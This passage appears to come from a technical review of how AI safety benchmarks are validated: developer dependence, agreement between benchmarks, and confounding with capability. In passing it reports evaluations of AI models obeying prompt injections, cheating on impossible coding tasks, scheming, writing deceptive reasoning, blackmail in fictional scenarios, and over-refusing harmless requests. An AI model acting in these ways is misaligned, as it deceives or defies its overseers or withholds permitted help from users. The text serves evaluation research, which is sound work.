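A simple way to check whether a result depends on any one developer is to repeat the analysis without each developer in turn. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did this for 17 developers, and none of its correlations of 0.20 or more changed sign. Researchers can also subtract each developer's average score and check whether the remaining differences still correlate.

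Neither method captures every relationship among models. The 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include 36 from Alibaba, but also versions of Meta's Llama listed under NVIDIA and Nous Research, and two entries that appear to be the same model. Parallel analysis uses random data from independent cases, so if the real cases are related, its threshold is too low and it may keep too many factors.

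Release dates create another form of dependence. As Krakauer points out, developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to be better at everything. OpenAI's 13 models span several generations. Two evaluations could correlate across them only because both scores rose over time, even if the improvements were unrelated. Shuffling the scores removes this trend along with any other source of correlation, so the permutation test cannot separate a shared trend from a closer link between the evaluations.

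Dependence matters little to a buyer choosing among those 24 models, because the ones that resist manipulation also tend to protect private data, whatever the reason. It becomes a problem when someone expects the same pattern in the next model, or in one from a developer outside the sample.

### Reconciling the three results

Differences between developers might explain much of the gap between Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54 and the 0.107 that Jagadeesh and colleagues found among OpenAI's models. For example, a general tendency could make up 54% of the variance in each of Petrova and Burden's behaviours, with the other 46% specific to that behaviour. If 85% of the general variance lay between developers, only 0.15 × 0.54, or about 0.08, would remain among models from a single developer. The average correlation among those models would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.46), or 0.15, which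 is not far from 0.107.

This calculation assumes that the specific part varies as much within one developer as across all of them. It also uses an average for all developers, and the scores of OpenAI's four models in Petrova and Burden's study varied more than those of most developers, from 3.69 to 4.53. The two lowest-scoring models, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, do not seem to be among the 13 in the later study, and their absence would have narrowed OpenAI's range.

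The gap may also exist because Petrova and Burden used one judge and one style of scenario, while OpenAI's evaluations varied in both. The two studies differ in their models as well as their tests, so comparing them cannot separate the explanations. Petrova and Burden have released their scores for every scenario, so other researchers could subtract each developer's average and recalculate the correlations without running any models. If the average correlation stayed near 0.5, the general factor would be more than a difference between companies. Running OpenAI's publicly available evaluations on other developers' models would also test whether differences between developers explain the gap.

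The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it uses, even in research on AI ability, where a general factor has more support. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. But the *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found a single general factor while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It gives this conflict as an example of what happens when researchers do not first ensure that their tests cover the relevant abilities.

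The results can depend on which models are included, even when the tests stay the same. In Krakauer's data, the first component of four ability tests explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four later models. With so few models, this drop could be due to chance.

For safety, the most important difference in content is how the two studies cover unnecessary refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark for it, which produced their strongest negative correlations. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is devoted to it, although their rubric rewards helpful answers. Petrova and Burden's data could therefore contain a single strong factor whether or not the highest-scoring models also refuse many harmless questions.

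## Agreement between independently built safety benchmarks

Researchers can test agreement by comparing how benchmarks with the same label rank models. If two teams each build a test of refusal, the models that do well on one should do well on the other, and a test of privacy should rank the models differently from both. Researchers have made such comparisons across dozens of safety benchmarks and found that those with the same label often rank models quite differently.

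### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists say that measures of the same property have *convergent validity* when they agree. For example, Kearns points out that a language model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different properties do not agree too closely. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs both, so a high correlation with a measure of a different property can count against it. Their classic case is a 1930s test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated with a test of general mental ability at least as strongly as with one another.

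Both kinds of validity are hard to check because every test combines a property with a method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with a study from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy and the word-association scores for courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The children probably gave classmates they liked high marks for everything, but a researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

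Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure several properties by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Suppose an evaluator tests refusal and honesty, each with multiple-choice questions and with free answers that a language model judges. In this invented example, 30% of the variance in each score comes from the property, 50% from the format and 20% from chance:

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, judged | Honesty, judged |
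|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Refusal, judged | 0.30 | 0 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, judged | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two correlations of 0.30 are the evidence of convergent validity, since they are between scores for the same property in different formats. They should be the highest correlations outside the brackets, but scores that share only a format correlate at 0.50. With the same shares of variance, ten multiple-choice benchmarks of ten unrelated properties would have an alpha of 0.91, the same as the ten fraud prompts.

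Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that are as different as possible. The items of one benchmark usually share an author, a format and a judge, so agreement among them is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement between benchmarks built by separate teams is better evidence of validity, especially if their formats differ.

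### Weak agreement under shared safety labels

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 model families. Few concepts are tested in every format, so existing benchmarks do not fill a table like the one above. The researchers therefore labelled each benchmark according to how its builders describe it. Seventeen benchmarks received one of four capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and the other 39 received one of seven safety labels: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

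They then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. Four were so easy that they did not separate the best model from a typical one. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models answered in the expected form. One of these required single-word replies, but the correct answers to 52 of its questions had two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label consistently ranked models alike. The average correlation within a safety label was 0.29 lower than within a capability label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near zero, and some had negative ones. Noise in the scores would weaken a real correlation but not reverse it. The gap between capability and safety labels was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released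 later, so it is not limited to older models.

Rankings discard a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks with pass/fail items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions of an item response model to 80% of the answers. In one version, each AI model had a single level that applied to both benchmarks. In the other, it had a separate level for each. They then used both versions to predict the remaining answers. Their measure of success, AUC, is the chance that a prediction ranks a random pass above a random fail, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much separate levels improved it:

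| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, partly because both versions already account for each item's difficulty. But the gain for safety labels is nearly three times the gain for capability labels, which supports the result from the rankings. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two refusal benchmarks that correlated at 0.89 in the factor analyses, are an exception to the general pattern.

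Models that did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42 when both were scored so that higher is better. The correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones, so developers may be getting better at avoiding the trade-off. The large gain in the last row of the table does not necessarily mean that there are two separate traits. As in the factor analysis of eight benchmarks, a single readiness to refuse could raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on the other, which the single-level version cannot describe. Even if there is only one trait, neither kind of benchmark can replace the other.

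Desai and colleagues warn against treating low correlations between benchmarks as a sign that they are poorly built. A safety concept may have many sides, as the Apgar score does, and it may depend on the task, the user and the standard that people apply. Their bias benchmarks show how sound tests of one concept can disagree. One, BBQ, includes questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as who is strong when all we know is that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the right answer is to say so. Another tests whether a model treats groups differently when the context justifies it. A model that ignored group membership entirely could do well on the first and badly on the second, even though both concern fairness.

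Still, if "bias" covers several properties that barely correlate, a developer who reports one bias score has given little evidence about the others.

### Agreement that comes from the format

Some bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race, so Desai and colleagues could repeat the comparison from the 1934 study. They found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. If the scores mainly reflected gender bias and racial bias, BBQ's gender score would instead correlate more strongly with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's own race score.

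They also took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and predicted how strongly each pair would correlate from two facts: whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a scoring format. They grouped the formats in two ways:

| Grouping of formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free answers matched exactly, free answers with a language-model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
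| Language-model judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

In the analysis with three formats, the coefficients for format and concept label were both statistically significant, but the one for format was twice as large. When the analysis used only two formats, the concept label did not improve the prediction. Desai and colleagues conclude that the use of a language-model judge predicts similarity between benchmarks better than a shared concept does.

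The second row is weaker evidence than its coefficient of 0.526 suggests. Nine of the ten refusal scores came from language-model judges, while none of the reasoning or comprehension scores did, so the coefficient may largely reflect the difference between refusal and ability rather than the use of a judge. The one refusal score that did not come from a judge was for the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the judged refusal tests, and they correlated at 0.50 with rankings on logic questions from the US law school admission test. This is only one benchmark, but it is consistent with the much clearer result for bias.

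The format result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, because it stayed the same when the researchers rescored four of the benchmarks with a different judge. The two judges may share some preferences, though.

Differences in scoring can also make similar tests disagree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across ten models, tau was 0.29 on vulnerabilities and 0.24 on attackers. Without ties, a tau of 0.29 means the tests agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The two benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting answers and accepting alternative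 names.

In the same study, one principal component explained 95% of the variance in accuracy across tasks. Large gaps between strong and weak models can produce most of such a component, but rankings also depend on small gaps between similar models. A suite can therefore look almost one-dimensional even when two of its tasks with the same name rank models differently.

The judge's instructions also matter more when models are similarly safe. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models on HarmBench using 12 different prompts for the judge. The average tau between the rankings was 0.89, so two prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. Only models in the middle of the ranking changed places. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports larger changes among small language models, whose ranks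 on AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench depended heavily on how the evaluator counted ambiguous responses. Choices like these could account for some of the disagreement between refusal benchmarks, but the wording of the judge's prompt alone probably could not reduce a strong correlation to zero among models as varied as the 53 in the larger comparison.

### A bias benchmark that ranks models like a reasoning test

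Correlations can also suggest that a benchmark has the wrong label. For each benchmark they suspected, Desai and colleagues calculated its average absolute correlation with benchmarks under another label and subtracted its average absolute correlation with the rest of its own group. For BBQ's accuracy score, the difference between reasoning and bias was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. One possible reason is that a model that answers "John" to the gym question may be relying on a stereotype or may have missed that the passage doesn't say who is strong.

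As a check, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. OR-Bench was closer to its own group than to any of three capability groups, by at least 0.52.

According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5 and Anthropic's February 2026 release of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who raised this score by improving a model's reasoning could report progress on bias without having changed how the model treats different groups.

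However, the test compares two averages, and the bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another, so any of them could look misplaced if it correlated moderately with something else. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy does not represent what the other bias benchmarks measure, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning. The researchers took the idea for the BBQ test from an earlier factor analysis, which makes the result more credible than their similar finding for another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair. They decided to test whether DecodingTrust-Fair resembled knowledge benchmarks after seeing the correlations in the same data.

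### Four benchmarks for AI agents

Disagreement can be just as strong among benchmarks for AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four such benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether a model breaks rules under pressure to meet a performance target.

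Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which compares the spread of the models' total ranks with the spread that identical rankings would produce. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. For the 11 models with all four scores, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time.

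A W of 0.10 may look like slight agreement, but unrelated rankings do not give a W of zero, because some models will have higher totals than others by luck. With m rankings, the average W from chance alone is 1/m, or 0.25 for four. W also converts into the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

mean correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (4 × 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.2

The four benchmarks therefore agreed slightly less than random rankings usually do. With 11 models, the mean correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

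The benchmarks target different risks, so their low agreement is mostly evidence about discriminant validity. A model may refuse to help a criminal and still obey instructions hidden in an email. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent share a target, yet attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every AgentDojo case and in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases. InjecAgent barely separates the 11 models, because no attacks succeeded against ten of them and only one succeeded against the other. Without InjecAgent, the published scores on the other three benchmarks still have a mean rank correlation of about −0.2.

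Much of the disagreement comes from AgentDojo, where a 100% success rate against three strong models is surprising. Li and colleagues consider it genuine because four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly, with a tau of 0.76 to 0.92. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same consistency. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, the mean correlation among the three benchmarks would be about 0.4 instead of −0.2. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but someone should repeat the AgentDojo tests before relying heavily on the low W. Small samples are another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent benchmarks among seven models, but it became 0.02 among 18.

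### Averages over benchmarks that disagree

The evidence that safety tests are redundant is much stronger for items within a benchmark than for benchmarks from different sources. A suite that combines several independently built benchmarks often contains a lot of separate information, and an overall average hides most of it. For example, if four benchmarks are uncorrelated and their scores vary equally, each correlates at only 0.50 with the average of the four.

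Models with different weaknesses can also have the same average. In the results from Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 35B both average 0.32, where higher is less safe. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm and 1.00 on AgentDojo, while Qwen 3.5 35B scored 0.16 and 0.76. Based on these scores, a company worried about criminal users would choose GPT-5.4, while one worried about malicious emails would choose Qwen 3.5 35B.

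A plain average also gives the most influence to the benchmarks whose scores vary most. InjecAgent has a quarter of the weight in this average but almost no effect on the ranking of the 11 models, because nearly all of them scored zero. An evaluator could rescale every benchmark to the same spread, but for InjecAgent that would turn one failure in 50 cases into a major difference between models.

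Dropping the benchmarks that disagree with the rest would raise alpha, but the remaining ones might agree only because they share a format. In the invented example of refusal and honesty, dropping benchmarks this way would keep the pairs with the same format instead of the pairs that measure the same property.

A safer approach is to test each property in at least two formats and report the scores separately. Desai and colleagues have released all their models' answers and scores, so the builder of a new multiple-choice refusal test could run it on some of the same models and check whether its results match those of the judged refusal tests or only those of other multiple-choice tests.

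## Statistical separation of safety scores from general capability

Safety scores can also correlate because general capability raises all of them. A model needs knowledge to avoid repeating a popular myth, reading skill to notice that a question has no answer, and reasoning to spot a disguised harmful request. More capable models could do better on all three even if their developers had done no extra work on safety. If ten safety benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with general capability and have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), and the ten scores will have an alpha of 0.91.

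### A capability score from the first principal component

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores track general capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread. They used each model's value on the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then tested the models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score.

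The models were open ones from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5, so the correlations describe that generation:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answering correctly | 0.77 |
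| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help build weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capability. Their yardstick was the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 0.675. A stricter yardstick, the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the capability score, leads to much the same conclusion. The score captured 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, so this correlation is about √0.708, or 0.84. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed the capability score almost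 as closely as the benchmarks used to compute it.

WMDP scores depend just as heavily on capability, but they fall as models get stronger, because stronger models know more about dangerous subjects. A developer can't raise the score by building a stronger model, so Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, though it is still largely a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

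The results for ethics seem to hold for newer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 53 models and found that ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, as did bias benchmarks. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability.

### How the scoring rule lets capability in

Two scores from the same answers can depend on capability to very different degrees. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. Across chat models, good Brier scores correlated at 0.955 with accuracy. A second measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. In a simplified form,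 the two are related by

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and since lower is better, the more accurate model wins.

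A weaker correlation with capability doesn't always mean a better measure, though. In R-Judge, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Specificity, which measures success on the safe records alone, correlated at 0.16, but a model that labelled every record safe would have perfect specificity.

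### Objections about the choice of models

Readers raised two objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong summary of the work. The commenter shash42 argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation would turn positive even though its questions had not changed. The other objection was that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

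The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, but considered them a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models improve. The co-author added that the method makes most sense for models built with the same mix of training techniques, or even from the same family.

Ren and colleagues' data weaken the objection. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 0.70 in these models, compared with 0.81 in chat models, so later safety training can't be the main reason for the correlation. For sycophancy, the correlations in base and chat models were almost identical.

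Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure how much scores vary. If the strongest model beats the weakest by only two points, the correlation can still be close to 1, but no developer could advertise the difference as a major advance. adamk, speaking only for themselves, accepted that the variance of the scores would express this more naturally.

Later results support the warning about samples. When Wang and colleagues tested their first nine models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but with 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. The correlation between this measure and knowledge was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, although the change could be due to chance. When they compared only models from the same developer, the correlation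 was positive for some developers and negative for others, with an average of −0.14. For resistance to jailbreaks, the average was 0.26. These averages are rough because each developer contributed only a few models, but they give little sign of a strong link between capability and safety among models from the same developer.

### How close capability is to one dimension

A single capability score is a good control only if it describes most of what models can do. Epoch AI tested this with its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, and found that this number predicts scores on individual benchmarks well. In a separate principal component analysis of the data, the first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

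*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation where data were complete, and five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of about four points. Results are similar for tests of AI agents. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the first component explained 73.7% of the variance among eight models that used the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the data included several harnesses, that share fell to 67.1%, and a second component, which reflected the harness, explained 10.1%.

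Epoch AI's small second component reflects the skill with tools that sets Anthropic's models apart. The five models that scored highest on it all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. An evaluator who removes only the first component leaves this difference in the data. Two safety tests for agents might then correlate because skill with tools raises scores on both, and the evaluator could mistake that skill for safety.

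### Separating capability from model size

Kearns tested whether a general ability factor is mostly a proxy for model size by analysing the results of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's parameter count predicted, so size explained some of the correlation but not most of it.

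Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

The weight w measures how much a capability grows with model size. The remainder accounts for differences in ability between models of the same size, and the error term accounts for quirks of a particular test, such as confusing instructions. Kearns also transformed the scores, because performance usually follows an S-shaped curve as models grow.

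An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. The new model produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns presents this as removing a proxy for size, but a version with transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the transformation probably split the dominant factor. When Kearns used the new model to predict results on tests left out of the analysis, its average error was smaller than that of principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

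Anyone who wanted to apply this approach to safety scores would also need parameter counts, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

### Removing capability from a correlation

Partial correlation estimates whether two safety scores, X and Y, would still agree among models of equal capability, C:

partial correlation = (r<sub>XY</sub> − r<sub>XC</sub> r<sub>YC</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>XC</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>YC</sub>²))

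The top line subtracts the agreement that capability alone would produce. The bottom line rescales the result, because both scores vary less once capability is gone. If the safety scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with capability, the result is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √(0.51 × 0.51) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22

The adjustment removes most of the apparent agreement between the scores. A suite of ten such scores would have an alpha of 0.94 before the adjustment and 0.73 after it.

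Even the remaining 0.22 might come from capability, because no index measures capability perfectly. Suppose the two safety scores each correlate at 0.775 with true capability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation of 0.6 (0.775 × 0.775) then comes entirely from capability. If the evaluator's index correlates at 0.90 with true capability, it will correlate at only 0.70 with each safety score, and the formula will again give 0.22. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they controlled for capability with two knowledge tests, which may not measure the ability to plan and use tools.

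Some agreement remains after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of jailbreak resistance across 19 models and found a partial correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) after controlling for knowledge. Both benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that they share more than general ability, although the interval is wide.

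The general alignment factor that Petrova and Burden found behind 37 behaviours overlaps much more with capability. Across the 19 models that had both scores, it correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability therefore explains 52% of the variance in the factor, and Petrova and Burden stress that nearly half remains unexplained. With so few models, the correlation could plausibly lie between 0.39 and 0.88, or 16% to 78% of the variance.

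A rough calculation suggests that removing capability would lower the average correlation between the 37 behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36, and alpha from 0.98 to 0.95. It assumes that capability affects behaviours only through the general factor. An average correlation of 0.54 implies that a typical behaviour correlates at about √0.54, or 0.73, with that factor. Multiplying this by the factor's 0.72 correlation with capability gives a correlation of 0.53 between a typical behaviour and capability. Capability alone probably doesn't explain why the behaviours agree, but the shared judge and the differences between developers could still explain much of the remaining agreement.

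Scores on other safety tests correlate far less with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents for risky behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

### Safe behaviour that requires competence

Subtracting capability from a safety score makes sense only if capability is not part of what the test should measure. A model that gives medical advice needs to know which drugs are dangerous together, and an agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake is unsafe even if it is willing to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues themselves note that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, although criminals could use them to do more harm.

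If safety consisted of capability and restraint in equal parts, and the two were uncorrelated, a perfect test of safety would correlate at 0.71 with capability, which Ren and colleagues would count as high. Removing capability from the score would leave only restraint, which would correlate at just 0.71 with safety. The adjustment would itself cause construct underrepresentation, because the score would no longer measure the part of safety that depends on capability.

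Progress on safety could create the same problem. adamk and colleagues describe the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If developers found them, stronger models would really be safer, and safety benchmarks would correlate highly with capability. Statistically removing capability from the safety scores would then leave little except noise.

Some adjustments remove more than intended. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, accuracy on a knowledge test correlated at 0.84 with cultural sensitivity, but at only 0.23 after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average. Subtracting the model averages also removes differences in overall ability between models, so the lower correlation can't show that those differences are irrelevant to safety.

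A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, since a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation of about zero. The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between models should look at unadjusted scores on a relevant safety test, because it will get a model's competence along with its restraint. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improves safety has to rule out a general gain in ability. They can do this more directly by applying the method to one model and measuring both safety and capability before and after.

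## Training experiments and comparisons with outside behaviour

Training experiments avoid the problems of comparing released models. If a researcher trains one of two identical copies of a model further on one behaviour, and its scores for other behaviours also change, the scores share a cause.

### Extra training on health conversations

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who had found only weak correlations among evaluations of OpenAI's models, ran such an experiment. They used a language model to write conversations that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. The conversations covered twelve domains, including law, engineering and health. One might require a model to correct an unsupported medical claim, and another to install a risky update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

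They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. A baseline model received only OpenAI's standard training data. For a second model, the researchers replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. For a third, the replacement 5% consisted only of health conversations. All three used the same amount of computing, and other people had built the evaluations in the table separately from the training data:

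| Content of the 5% | Evaluations | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19, none on health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The health-only model improved most clearly on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, where it scored 0.40 for not cheating, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. It also wrote less deceptive reasoning. Another model, whose 5% left out health and science, still improved on tests of medical and mental-health advice.

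In one experiment, training a model on patients' questions made it cheat less at programming. This is the best evidence against the claim that safety evaluations agree only because they are redundant. Something inside the model must affect both behaviours. The effect can't come from near-identical prompts, because the two tasks use different ones, or from differences between companies, because every model in the experiment came from the same company.

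The experiment also shows that a weak correlation between two tests does not rule out a common cause. Two tests of reward hacking, School of Reward Hacks and EvilGenie, did not correlate strongly across OpenAI's released models, yet the model trained with conversations from all twelve domains improved on the first and on a variant of the second. The released models may differ mainly in ways that affect the two tests separately.

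But a common cause does not make the tests interchangeable. An exercise programme may improve strength, sleep and blood pressure, but a doctor who wants to know a patient's blood pressure still has to measure it.

### Other reasons for the scores to rise together

To check whether the new conversations would have improved scores regardless of which behaviour was rewarded, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward produced significant gains on seven. This control also makes it less likely that the baseline was an unlucky training run, since a second model without the special reward scored about the same. But the error bars reflect variation between samples of answers, not between training runs of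 the same recipe.

Refusals explain some of the improvement. The model trained with conversations from all twelve domains refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On prompts that neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But seven of those 20 evaluations test the same traits that the researchers trained. The average gain on the other 13 was 0.061. Two important gains disappeared almost entirely, with scores of 0.549 and 0.551 for avoiding scheming, and 0.613 and 0.610 for avoiding deceptive reasoning. The extra refusals are not necessarily a fault, since refusing may be the right response to some of these prompts, but they suggest that part of the common cause is the familiar readiness to refuse.

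The same model was also more capable than the baseline. It correctly answered 76.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%, and solved 30.5% of a set of software engineering tasks, against 23.4%. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training did not damage the model's abilities. But the two models therefore differed in more than their values, so better reasoning may have contributed to some of the safety gains.

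Shared graders are harder to rule out as an explanation. The evaluations use varied grading procedures, and physicians wrote the criteria for some of the health tests. But if several language-model judges give higher scores to answers that admit uncertainty and explain their assumptions, training a model to write that way would raise its scores on many tests at once. Comparing gains on judged evaluations with gains on those scored automatically by software would show how large this effect is.

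### Whether a single trait produced the gains

If one trait were responsible for all the gains, the size of each gain should follow a pattern. In a factor model with one dimension,

change in score = loading × change in the trait

If training raises scores only by strengthening the trait, evaluations that load heavily on it should improve most, and an evaluation with a loading of zero should not change. Several evaluations appear in both the training experiment and OpenAI's earlier principal component analysis, so researchers could compare the gains with the loadings. Scores near their maximum would need separate treatment because they have little room to rise.

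The three significant regressions count against the simplest version of this account. Raising one trait can lower a score only if the score loads negatively on that trait, as OR-Bench-Hard did on readiness to refuse. Otherwise, the training must have changed something else too. Anyone who looked only at the suite's total would see an average gain of nine points and miss the regressions.

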